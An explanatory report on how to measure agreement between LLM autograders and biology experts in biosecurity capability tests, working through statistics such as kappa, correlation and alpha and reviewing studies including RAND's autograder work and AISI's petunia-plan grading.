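Suppose experts and an autograder both grade the same ten petunia plans on AISI's scale from 0 to 10. These plans form a validation set, the answers that both the experts and the autograder have graded. The experts' reference grades are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The autograder gives every plan one point more, so its scores are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Depending on the statistic, an evaluator could report that the autograder and the experts agree perfectly or not at all.

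### Percentage agreement

Percentage agreement is the percentage of answers on which two graders give the same result. In the example, agreement is 0% if scores must match exactly and 100% if they can differ by up to one point. A plan counts as feasible if it scores 5 or higher. The experts pass three plans, which they graded 6, 7 and 8, and the autograder passes those three and three more. Both fail the four weakest, so they agree on the feasibility of seven of the ten plans, or 70%.

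The 70% agreement rate doesn't show whether the autograder's errors are passing bad plans or failing feasible ones, or how much of the agreement is due to chance. A program that gave every plan a 4, whatever the text, would also agree with the experts on seven of the ten plans, because most of the plans are bad. Its errors would be the opposite of the autograder's, since it would fail all three feasible plans.

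### Average error

Normalized mean absolute error is the average distance between the autograder's score and the reference grade, divided by the length of the scale:

error = (|*a*₁ − *e*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ − *e*ₙ|) / (*n* × *L*)

Here *a* is the autograder's score, *e* the reference grade, *n* the number of answers and *L* the length of the scale. In the example, ten errors of one point on a ten-point scale give 10 / (10 × 10) = 0.10.

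Dev and colleagues use this statistic for their autograders. Dividing by the length of the scale lets them compare results on essays scored from 1 to 6 with results on biology questions that have one to 22 rubric items. This division can also make similar mistakes look very different. If the evaluator divides each error by the length of that question's own rubric, one misjudged item counts as an error of 1.00 on a one-item rubric and about 0.05 on a 22-item one.

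The formula drops the sign of each error, so an autograder that was a point too generous on half the plans and a point too harsh on the other half would also score 0.10. The average signed difference distinguishes the two autograders, since it is +1 in the example and would be 0 for the second. An error of 0.10 is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the reference grades are close to 4 and the program that always prints 4 gets 0.17.

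The formula also treats every point as equal. Dubois and colleagues warn that on a rubric scale, a step from 5 to 6 might cross a fundamental threshold while a step from 9 to 10 is a small improvement. On AISI's scale, the important step is from 4 to 5, where the autograder's extra point changes the verdict on three plans.

### Correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

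*r* = Σ(*e* − *ē*)(*a* − *ā*) / √[Σ(*e* − *ē*)² × Σ(*a* − *ā*)²]

where *ē* and *ā* are the two averages and Σ means adding up over all the answers. It runs from −1 to 1. Adding a point to every score also adds a point to the average, so each plan's distance from the average stays the same and *r* is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the autograder halved every expert grade, although no plan would then reach 5.

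Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks instead of scores, with tied answers sharing a rank. It is also 1.0 in the example. It uses only the order of the answers, so it discards even more information than Pearson, including how far apart the scores are.

Large shifts of this kind occur in practice. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), two grader models scored the same 595 answers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.895, but one model's scores were on average 0.122 lower. The paper cites the high correlation as support for its grading method, which is reasonable if the scores are used to rank models but not if they are compared with a threshold. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses correlation only as a first filter, because a grader's scores can correlate perfectly with people's even if the grader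 is consistently harsher.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Under this standard, developers should report a statistic on how well the autograder agreed with experts, which can be a Spearman correlation. Spearman correlation measures only how similarly the autograder and the experts rank the plans, so a developer could meet this requirement with a perfect 1.0 even if the autograder passes twice as many plans as the experts do.

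Correlation also needs labels with a natural order. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* that correlation isn't valid for labels such as "correct" and "contradictory", which name kinds of answer rather than levels of quality.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.70 for feasibility. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the agreement expected if each grader kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. The experts pass 30% of the plans and the autograder 60%, so both would pass a plan 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the time and both would fail it 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the time. That makes *p*ₑ 0.46, and κ = (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44. The program that prints 4 gets a κ of 0 because its agreement with the experts is no better than chance.

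Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often 21 language models preferred the same chatbot answer as human experts. On one collection of comparisons, the model with the highest kappa matched the experts 85% of the time, yet its kappa was only 0.51. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that can't explain the whole gap, because with two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from comparisons that people called ties, which the percentage leaves out and the kappa apparently includes.

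Kappa becomes unstable when almost every plan gets the same grade, as happens when a weak model writes the plans, because it then depends almost entirely on a few plans. Suppose experts pass one plan out of 50. If the autograder also passes one plan, but a different one, the two agree on 96% of the plans and kappa is −0.02. If it passes the plan the experts passed and one other, kappa is 0.66. If it passes only the plan the experts passed, kappa is 1.00.

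*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because one label dominates its validation sets. It uses percentage agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1; the last two estimate chance agreement in ways that are less sensitive to a dominant label. These statistics may be too lenient for a safety test. In the case where the autograder passed the wrong plan and missed the only feasible one, PABAK is still 0.92 and AC1 is 0.96. Publishing the four counts behind the statistics would be better: the number of plans that both graders passed, that both failed, that only the expert passed, and that only the autograder passed.

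An average kappa can also hide poor agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three grader models with a human consensus on chatbot responses to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. In a biology rubric, low agreement on one criterion could matter a great deal if a plan fails without meeting that criterion.

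### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa counts a near miss as a complete miss. Applied to the exact scores in the example, it is −0.10, because the autograder never gives the same score as the experts. Weighted kappa charges a penalty that grows with the distance between the scores:

κ(weighted) = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

To find the chance penalty, we pair every expert grade with every autograder score, which makes 100 pairs. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two grades. It averages 1 for the real pairs and 2.6 for the 100 pairs, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/2.6 = 0.62. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance. The averages are 1 and 10.38, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/10.38 = 0.90.

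Researchers often describe these values in words. On the scale that Han and colleagues use, a kappa below 0 is "poor", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". The same ten pairs of scores fall into all three categories depending on the weights used, so a kappa means little unless its weights are reported.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

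α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two grades in the whole set. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades, which is useful when each expert has graded only some of the answers. The evaluator has to choose how to measure disagreement. With squared differences between scores, alpha in the example is 0.90, and 0.42 on feasibility alone.

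If an evaluator puts several experts and the autograder into one calculation, the experts' agreement with one another raises the result. If three experts had all given the expert grades in the example, alpha on feasibility for the four graders together would be 0.69, up from 0.42, even though the autograder's grades were the same.

Alpha also doesn't show whether disagreement is random or reflects a consistent shift in scores. In simulated data, Dubois and colleagues found an alpha below zero between human graders and autograders, which would normally suggest that the grades were useless. They then used a statistical model to estimate each grader's leniency or severity and subtracted it from that grader's scores. Alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in leniency.

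The table compares the lenient autograder with the program that prints 4 for every plan. The experts' own average is 4.1.

| Statistic | Autograder, one point too generous | Program that prints 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Agreement on exact score | 0% | 30% |
| Agreement on feasibility | 70% | 70% |
| Normalized mean absolute error | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1.0 | undefined |
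| Kappa on feasibility | 0.44 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.90 | 0 |
| Alpha, squared differences | 0.90 | 0.05 |

### When experts disagree

Experts make mistakes, which limits how high an agreement statistic can be. Suppose each expert's grade is the grade a plan deserves plus a random error, and two experts' grades correlate at 0.64. An autograder that gave every plan exactly the grade it deserved would correlate with either expert at only √0.64 = 0.80. It could exceed 0.80 only by sharing that expert's mistakes, and it could lose agreement by being right where the experts were wrong.

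A correlation of 0.80 might therefore be excellent or mediocre, depending on how well the experts agree with one another. Evaluators can easily make this comparison unfair by correlating the autograder with the experts' average but the experts with one another. The average of three experts is more reliable than any one of them, because some of their errors cancel out. Under the same assumptions, an autograder exactly as error-prone as a single expert would correlate at 0.73 with the average of three. An evaluator who compared that with the 0.64 correlation between individual experts would wrongly conclude that the autograder was better than a single expert.

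An autograder's agreement with an expert should be compared with the agreement between two experts on the same answers. Han and colleagues did this with 1,994 answers, each graded by three people. They averaged the kappa between each model and each person, and compared it with the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. Several models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. These graders were checking answers against a reference answer, and people probably agree less when grading long protocols.

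How the experts prepared also affects the comparison. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) had two biology education experts and several models grade high-school students' explanations of why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. Each answer was graded on ten yes-or-no criteria, and the experts differed on an average of 0.20 criteria per answer for the smoking question and 0.29 for the anaemia question. One expert had written the rubric, and the other had used it previously and discussed it with the first expert before grading. Two experts working only from the written rubric would probably agree less, which would make the models look better by comparison.

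McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report agreement between human graders. Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement caused by a vague rubric, but no rubric can settle a question on which biologists disagree. For such questions, a single reference grade suggests more precision than exists, and the evaluator would do better to show the range of expert grades.

To tell whether an autograder disagrees with experts more than they disagree with each other, at least two experts must grade the same responses. Dev and colleagues use a second biology benchmark, TwistDNA, which tests whether an AI agent can order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software. Three experts split the grading, so each attempt has only one expert grade. If the autograder disagrees with that expert, we can't tell from the grades alone whether another expert would have disagreed as much.

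### Many answers to few questions

With only ten answers, every figure in the example is very uncertain. For agreement on seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is about 40% to 89%. Grading more answers narrows the interval, but much less if they are all responses to the same few questions.

The autograder that accepted generic vectors in the petunia plans shows why. If it misreads that requirement in one plan, it will probably misread it in most of the others. Across ninety plans, it would then repeat the same mistake many times, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing about how it handles other tasks.

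A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent answers that a clustered set is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number per question, and ρ is how strongly the autograder's errors on the same question resemble one another, from 0 to 1. TwistDNA has six tasks, seven models and ten runs per model. If every model attempted every task in each run, there were 420 attempts, or 70 per task. These are worth about 53 independent attempts if ρ is 0.1, about 19 if ρ is 0.3, and only six if ρ is 1.

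An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole questions instead of single answers when calculating a confidence interval, though with six questions even that interval is rough. Dubois and colleagues suggest a statistical model with a term for each question and another for each pairing of grader and question. The second term would show whether an autograder was lenient on the petunia task but not elsewhere. When expert time is fixed, having experts grade a few answers to many questions is usually better than having them grade many answers to a few.

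### Averages and single answers

An autograder can match the experts' average while being wrong about nearly every answer. Suppose it gave the ten plans the experts' grades in reverse order, with an 8 for the worst plan and a 1 for the best. Its average would be 4.1, the same as the experts', but the correlation between its grades and theirs would be −0.94.

A less extreme version of this occurs when evaluators correlate the average scores of several models. Suppose the quality of each model's answers has a standard deviation of 2 points, and so do the autograder's random errors. On single answers from one model, the autograder's correlation with perfect grades is 0.71. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point and each average covers 100 answers, the errors mostly cancel out, and the autograder's averages have a correlation of 0.98 with the true averages.

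The 0.98 is the relevant figure for an evaluator who only wants to rank models, but not for one who wants to know what share of plans are feasible or to pick out the most dangerous answers for experts to read. A matching average isn't a safe basis even for a threshold decision, because the match may not hold for other models. In the example, the program that prints 4 comes within 0.1 of the experts' average, but it would still report 4.0 for a much stronger model.

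### Other rubrics, graders and answers

Agreement depends on the rubric, the grader and the answers being graded. Deng and colleagues had one model grade school science answers using two, three or five labels. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable with more labels, but the fall in kappa suggests that the finer distinctions were also harder. A grader that agrees well with experts on whether a plan is feasible may therefore agree less well with them on its score out of 10.

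Changing the question can affect a grader's agreement with experts as much as changing the rubric. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used similar questions about smoking and anaemia, with the same rubric for both. Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the expert on an average of 0.91 criteria for the smoking question and 3.86 for the anaemia question. Among the models given only a few graded examples, it was the best on smoking and by far the worst on anaemia. The researchers took their prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage, but the GPT models performed about equally well on both questions. A newer model isn't necessarily a better grader, since GPT-5.2 showed no advantage over GPT-4o when both had the same number of examples.

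The ranking of models can also change from one dataset to another. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 models by kappa on several datasets of paired answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a dataset of human preferences and twentieth on one that tested whether answers were correct.

The quality of the answers may be the easiest of these conditions to overlook. On the smoking question, GPT-5.2 differed from the expert on an average of about three of the ten criteria when an answer met six of them, but on only 0.09 when it met all ten. The second human grader stayed close to the first across the whole range. A validation set made up mostly of very good and very poor answers would have hidden the model's difficulty with answers of middling quality.

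Some statistics also depend on which answers are graded, even if the autograder grades in the same way. Suppose the experts had given five plans a 3 and the other five a 4, and the autograder had again given each one point more. The error would still be 0.10 and the correlation 1.0. But alpha would fall from 0.90 to 0.05, because the plans' grades would vary so little, and agreement on feasibility would fall to 50%. If the experts had instead graded every plan between 0 and 3, agreement on feasibility would be 100%.

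That last case is a particular risk in biosecurity, because evaluators often have to validate an autograder on answers from older, weaker models. In the main comparison by Dev and colleagues, all 48 biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model released in 2023. An autograder that grades one point too high could look faultless on plans that experts would grade 3 or below, but then pass unworkable plans from a better model that experts would grade 4.

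## How closely have autograders matched biology experts?

In the first of two RAND studies on this question, published in June 2025, Persaud and colleagues asked 11 language models questions about biology and had them write step-by-step protocols for common laboratory techniques. An autograder scored the answers using the researchers' own rubrics. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now several generations old, received the highest scores. Models with better general reasoning also tended to score higher. This is mildly encouraging, but an autograder that simply rewarded fluent writing could produce the same pattern.

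Persaud and colleagues also reported that, in preliminary investigations, the autograder reached parity with human experts. Parity would be strong evidence if it meant that the autograder was as close to each expert as the experts were to one another, but much weaker evidence if it meant only that the autograder and the experts gave the same average score. The researchers called for a more rigorous study of the autograder's accuracy before anyone drew firm conclusions, and planned to add techniques and questions that cover other kinds of threat.

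### Five ways to prompt an autograder

RAND's second study, from April 2026, partly provides that more rigorous test. Dev and colleagues reused 48 questions from the first study, along with Mistral-7B's answers and the three biologists' grades. They measured how much five models' grades differed from the biologists' average with different kinds of prompt.

Two of the methods are the single prompt and the item-by-item prompts described earlier, which they call the single rubric and the list of items. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric to add a description of an expert grader, explicit decision rules and worked examples, and the autograder then uses the longer version. In criteria decomposition, a model splits a general rubric into a tree of narrower criteria, and an algorithm searches for the best weight for each. The fifth method uses DSPy, a software framework that tries many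 wordings of a prompt and keeps the one with the lowest error on a set of practice answers.

Criteria decomposition suits subjective rubrics, such as those for essays. The biology rubrics were already lists of specific items, so Dev and colleagues tried only the other four methods on them. The table shows the normalized mean absolute error for each combination of model and method (lower is better).

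| Grader | Single rubric | List of items | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Nonexpert humans | 0.187 | | | |

GPT-4.1 with the single rubric came closest to the experts, with an error of 0.120, or an average difference of 1.2 points on a ten-item rubric. The estimate is rough because there were only 48 answers (95% confidence interval 0.086 to 0.163).

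Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, but on these answers the best method depended on the grader. The single rubric worked best for the two full-sized models, and the list of items, graded in separate prompts, worked best for the three smaller ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained the most from the list of items, which cut its error from 0.263 to 0.155. Across all five graders, the list of items had a lower average error than the single rubric (0.146 against 0.168), almost entirely because of Haiku. Its error also varied less between graders, ranging only from 0.136 to 0.155, so it may be the safer choice for an evaluator who has no expert grades with which to choose a grader.

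The more elaborate methods rarely helped. Rewriting the rubric increased every grader's error except Haiku's, which barely changed. DSPy had almost no effect on GPT-4.1's error but more than doubled GPT-4o's.

The evidence for the single rubric is stronger on other material. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests and chatbots' responses, which Dev and colleagues graded from 0 (refusal) to 3 (full compliance). On these responses, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.098 with the single rubric and 0.436 with the rewritten one, while Prometheus, the specialised grading model, had an error of 0.346. The study's main finding, that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparisons with weaker autograders on HarmBench and the DNA-ordering test. Dev and colleagues made no such comparison for the 48 biology answers.

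### How good is an error of 0.12?

Whether 0.120 is a good result depends on how much the experts differed from one another, but the study's results tables include nonexperts and not experts. If a typical biologist differed from two colleagues by 0.15, an autograder that differed from them by 0.12 would grade slightly better than the biologist. If the biologist differed by only 0.05, the autograder would be more than twice as far off.

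Some of the error is unavoidable. If a rubric has a single item and two of the three experts award the point, their average is 0.67, so an autograder that gives the majority grade of 1 still has an error of 0.33. Dev and colleagues suspect that wrong expert grades, ambiguous questions and missing information account for some of the remaining error. If so, the autograder may be better than its score suggests, and testing a newer grader on these 48 answers may not reveal whether it is better.

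The study compares the autograder with the three nonexpert research assistants, whose average error was 0.187. GPT-4.1 had a lower error than the assistants with all four methods, while Haiku had a higher error with three of them.

Dev and colleagues tested the difference between the assistants and GPT-4.1 with the single rubric. They had chosen this model and rubric because of their results on other datasets. If they had instead picked the best of 20 results on the same 48 answers, some of GPT-4.1's lead would probably have been luck. A simple regression put the gap at 5.3 percentage points, which was statistically significant. In their strictest regression, which added a separate term for each grader because some people grade more accurately than others, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant.

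Dev and colleagues describe the smaller figure as the gap between the autograder and the average nonexpert error, which they put at about 14%. But the three assistants' average error was 18.7%. A regression that compares graders usually measures them against one grader who serves as the baseline, so the 14% is probably a single assistant's error. If so, the other two averaged about 21%, and the autograder did about as well as one relatively accurate nonexpert and much better than the other two.

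Either way, the sample was too small to show whether the autograder or the nonexpert was more accurate. Dev and colleagues calculated that their pilot could reliably detect only a gap of 8 points or more, which is larger than either estimate. The standard error in the strictest regression was 2.1 points, so the data are compatible with an autograder that is anywhere from 5.6 points more accurate than the nonexpert to 2.6 points less accurate. The regressions also used three sets of grades from the autograder, but Dev and colleagues had set its temperature to zero, so those sets were probably almost identical and added much less information than grades from three different people would have.

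The paper is also unclear about what help the assistants had. According to the main text, their instructions discouraged using outside resources such as web searches, but according to the appendix, they were neither encouraged nor discouraged from using the internet or AI tools. If any of them consulted a chatbot, the comparison was partly between two models.

In biosecurity, the choice is usually between an autograder and an expert, and a comparison with nonexperts can't justify replacing experts. Dev and colleagues recommend autograders only to replace or supplement nonexpert graders, and they urge benchmark developers to check an autograder against experts in the field before using it.

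### Logs of an agent ordering DNA

The autograders came much closer to the experts on TwistDNA, the DNA-ordering test for AI agents. The grader reads a log of what the agent did, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and scores the agent's success from 0 to 6. Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 with the single rubric had an error of 0.038, or less than a quarter of a point on that scale. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Haiku all had errors of 0.060 or less. The single rubric beat the list of items for all five graders.

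Four of the five models had exactly the same error, 0.188, with the DSPy-optimised prompts. The most likely explanation is that all four gave every log the same score. If so, a grader could get an error of 0.188 without reading the logs, and GPT-4.1's error was only a fifth of that.

A similar figure would be useful for the 48 biology answers. If Mistral-7B's answers were mostly poor, a program that gave them all a zero might have an error not far above 0.120. Much of the autograder's apparent accuracy would then be due to how bad the answers were.

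Logs may be easier to grade than protocols. A log records whether the agent placed the order, so the grader mainly has to find the relevant lines, whereas a protocol doesn't record whether it worked. Still, the results on logs show that an autograder can handle a very long text when the evidence it needs is in the text.

Each log has only one expert grade, so the reference grades are less reliable than those for the biology answers. The significance tests covered 70 logs from six tasks, so the result might not hold for agents doing other kinds of laboratory work.

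### Stronger answers and newer graders

An evaluator in 2026 has better graders than Dev and colleagues did, but also has to grade better answers. These changes affect accuracy in opposite directions, and the RAND results don't show which effect is larger.

A petunia plan from a model as weak as Mistral-7B might never mention the chloroplast, and almost any grader would notice. A current model would probably mention it and describe the whole procedure in confident detail, so the grader would have to judge whether the details were right. That takes more knowledge than checking whether a topic comes up. The AISI experts who downgraded most of the plans they rechecked were reading plans from much stronger models than Mistral-7B.

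The graders have changed too. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, and their best grader, GPT-4.1, dates from early 2025. Sivakumar and colleagues graded BenchBench-Protocol with GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model that reasons before it answers. A grader like this may catch mistakes that GPT-4.1 would miss, but newer models don't always grade better. GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4o at grading student answers.

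Current models' answers to hard biology questions are often partly right. The nine models in BenchBench-Protocol averaged between 34% and 59% of the available points. Liu and colleagues found that five models averaged between 40% and 58% on LifeSciBench. They describe many cases in which a model completed most of a task but missed a requirement, which suggests that the LifeSciBench averages are not just a mix of excellent and terrible answers. Autograders therefore need to be accurate on answers that are about half right.

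### Partly correct answers

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used high-school students' answers to questions about smoking and anaemia to test how closely autograders match biology experts. For 152 answers to each question, they counted how many of the ten criteria each grader marked differently from the first expert, who had written the rubric.

The researchers ran each language model three times on every criterion and used the majority result. They also tested a much smaller language model they had trained on 669 graded student answers. The table shows the average number of disagreements for the anaemia question, with ten graded examples in each prompt for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

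| Criteria met, according to the first expert | Second expert | Small trained model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 2.62 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 2.78 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 1.82 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both GPT models agreed with the expert on every criterion when an answer was fully correct, and on nearly every criterion when it was completely wrong. But when an answer met four or six of the ten criteria, they disagreed with the expert on more than two. On this question, the second expert disagreed with the first on an average of at most half a criterion at every level of correctness. This suggests that partly correct answers aren't inherently ambiguous, since two people who knew the rubric well could agree on them.

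Across all the answers to both questions, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 disagreed with the first expert about five to eight times as often as the second expert did. The RAND tables lack this comparison with a human expert. Overall, each GPT model disagreed with the first expert on between 14% and 17% of the criteria. These rates aren't directly comparable to GPT-4.1's error of 0.120 in the RAND study, which is based on total scores. If a grader wrongly awards one point and wrongly withholds another, the total score is still right, so the RAND study would count no error, while Gurin Schleifer and colleagues would count two.

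Adding graded examples helped GPT-4o, but the gains shrank after six. On the anaemia question, it averaged 2.01 disagreements with two examples, 1.47 with six and 1.38 with ten. The small trained model did better, with 0.88, mostly because it graded partly correct answers more accurately. It isn't an obvious solution for biosecurity, because each question would need its own large set of graded answers. At five minutes an answer, an expert would need about 56 hours to grade 669 of them.

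Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest letting an autograder grade the clearly good and clearly bad answers and sending the rest to a person. This could work well in a classroom, but it would save less time in a biosecurity test if most of the answers fell in the middle. It also relies on the autograder to identify the answers it can't grade reliably. If it mistakenly gave full marks to a flawed petunia plan, no expert would see the plan.

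The study counted disagreements without examining their direction, so it doesn't show whether the models were too generous or too harsh on partly correct answers. Some earlier studies it cites found GPT-4 too lenient with weak student answers, while another found that leniency varied with the model and the course. The direction matters if evaluators use the scores to decide whether a plan is feasible.

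These results may not carry over to long protocols. The students wrote short explanations in Hebrew, and each question had one expected line of reasoning. A long protocol gives the grader more text that might support a criterion, but also more places where it could miss a mistake. Like many biology tests, the study used separate yes-or-no criteria, with a separate prompt for each. Its models still had trouble with answers of middling quality.

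### When the other grader is also a model

Evaluators sometimes check an autograder against another model because it is quicker than asking experts. Sivakumar and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Opus 5 and found that the two graders were within one level of each other on 99.95% of criteria. However, the scale has only three levels, so even two graders picking marks at random would be within one level of each other 78% of the time.

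Claude Opus 5 also gave the higher mark in most of the disagreements. Its higher average score implies that it did so in about four out of five, if all the criteria carried equal weight. Claude Opus 5 may have been too generous, or GPT-5.6 Terra may have been too strict. The comparison doesn't show which grader was closer to a biologist's grading, because no biologist graded the answers.

At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each benchmark task and its rubric, and Sivakumar and colleagues kept only the tasks that received high ratings. This is good evidence that the rubrics contain the right criteria, but it doesn't show that a model applies them correctly.

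The RAND study gives an example of what can go wrong when models check models. DSPy and criteria decomposition both needed practice answers with known grades, but expert-graded answers were scarce. Dev and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write answers meant to deserve a particular score. A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, graded each one, and the researchers kept the answer only if its grade matched the intended score. An expert then reviewed the collection and corrected any grades that seemed wrong.

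Autograders did much better on these practice answers than on real ones. With criteria decomposition, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on practice essays and 0.142 on real student essays graded by experts. Haiku's error rose from 0.110 to 0.180. Dev and colleagues think the methods had adapted too closely to the practice answers, which probably didn't resemble the real ones. The selection process may have made this worse by excluding every answer on which the two models disagreed, since those may have been the hardest to grade.

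To check the autograder in LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues had independent experts score a sample of the models' answers with the same rubrics. The sample was stratified, or drawn from different categories so that each was represented. The researchers compared the two sets of scores using correlation, mean absolute error and agreement on whether an answer passed. They also looked for patterns in the disagreements, especially on tasks with attached files and tasks that required an exact output, such as a DNA sequence.

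This design avoids several weaknesses of the RAND study. The answers came from recent models, the human graders were experts, and the comparison covered the verdict as well as the score. The verdict needs its own check because a small scoring error can reverse it. An answer needs 70% of the points to pass LifeSciBench, so if an expert gives it 72% and the autograder gives it 68%, they differ by only 4 percentage points but reach opposite verdicts. If they give it 95% and 75%, they differ by 20 percentage points but both pass it. However, the paper's section on grader validation lists these statistics without their values, so although it describes a good check, it doesn't show how closely the autograder matched the experts.

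Even a very good result on LifeSciBench might not apply to a biosecurity test. LifeSciBench's rubrics went through at least two rounds of expert review, and reviewers checked that a grader could judge each criterion objectively. A less carefully prepared rubric would probably be harder to apply. OpenAI also excluded or restricted material in LifeSciBench that could create biological safety risks, and BenchBench-Protocol uses tasks from ordinary research. RAND's 48 sensitive questions are closer to what a biosecurity evaluator has to grade. But the answers came from Mistral-7B, so an evaluator would still need experts to grade a sample of answers from the model under test.

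## Which errors do autograders miss?

A feasibility error is a mistake or omission that would make a protocol fail in the laboratory. A petunia plan might describe every stage in detail and still fail because of one wrong temperature. A mistake like this counts as one missed point among many in the RAND studies' average error, so an autograder could do well on that measure and still pass plans that wouldn't work.

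### How a failing protocol can meet every criterion

Many criteria only check whether an answer mentions something. For example, one might require a protocol for growing bacteria to "include an incubation step". *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turned sound protocols into faulty ones with changes such as lowering an incubation temperature from 37°C to 4°C. Both versions would meet the criterion because both include an incubation step, even though bacteria that thrive at 37°C barely grow at 4°C.

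Autograders can also miss steps in the wrong order and choices that are reasonable separately but don't work together. For example, a plan for genetically modifying petunias might add a marker gene that makes the altered cells glow, then tell the user to look for blue cells. Researchers use both kinds of marker, but the blue colour comes from a different gene, so the user would find no blue cells.

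Finally, a plan may use a general term where the user needs a specific one. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a measured volume of a common salt solution becomes "an appropriate amount of buffer". The generic vectors in AISI's petunia plans are a similar case.

Rubric writers can make criteria more precise, for example by requiring incubation at 37°C. But each added detail takes expert time, and a precise criterion can fail a plan that would have worked, such as one that incubates the bacteria at 30°C for longer. AISI had this problem with the vector.

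### The expert check on the petunia plans

AISI is most interested in plans that score at least 5, because of what they could imply about a model's capabilities. For each task, it randomly picks five plans the autograder rated feasible and asks two experts to grade them. Pencharz and colleagues report that on the petunia task, the experts downgraded more than 70% of the plans they checked, often because a plan used a generic vector where the rubric required a named one.

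The sample was small. If the experts checked five plans, "more than 70%" means at least four, and the 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 38% to 96%. They may have checked a few more, since most people would describe four out of five as 80%. Pencharz and colleagues don't report how often the two experts agreed with each other.

The experts saw only plans that the autograder had rated feasible, so they would probably downgrade some even if the autograder had no overall bias. Suppose ten plans all deserve a 4, and the autograder gives five of them a 5 and the other five a 3. Its errors average to zero, but experts who regraded only the plans with a 5 would downgrade every one. But chance doesn't explain why the autograder kept accepting generic vectors, so some of the downgrades probably came from consistent leniency. Such leniency is compatible with the strong correlation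 between AISI's autograder and its experts, because a constant shift in scores doesn't change the correlation.

It is unclear how much the check should change AISI's results, because Pencharz and colleagues don't report how many plans fell below 5, the cutoff for feasibility. If experts would have moved 70% of o1-preview's passing plans below 5, the share of its plans counted as feasible would fall from 86% to about 26%. But a plan that drops from 9 to 7 also counts as downgraded and remains feasible, so the share that experts would call feasible could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 86%.

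### Would the downgraded plans have failed?

A plan that scored below 5 might still have worked, since the experts graded plans against the rubric's written requirements, not on whether they thought the plans would fail. A plant biologist who read "use a chloroplast transformation vector" could probably choose a suitable one, but a beginner might not know where to start. Whether the omission would make the plan fail therefore depends on who is following it, and a biosecurity evaluator may care more about the beginner.

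Pencharz and colleagues themselves question the requirement to name the vector, and suggest considering how much detail a human expert would give in reply to such a general prompt. AISI had no expert-written plans for comparison. If experienced biologists would also leave the vector unnamed, the rubric set a higher standard for the models than experts would meet.

The check therefore shows that the autograder didn't apply the rubric as written, but not that 70% of the plans contained feasibility errors. To find that out, AISI could have asked the experts for a second grade based on their own judgement. Among the plans they marked down under the rubric, any they expected to work would point to a problem with the rubric, and any they expected to fail would point to a problem with the autograder.

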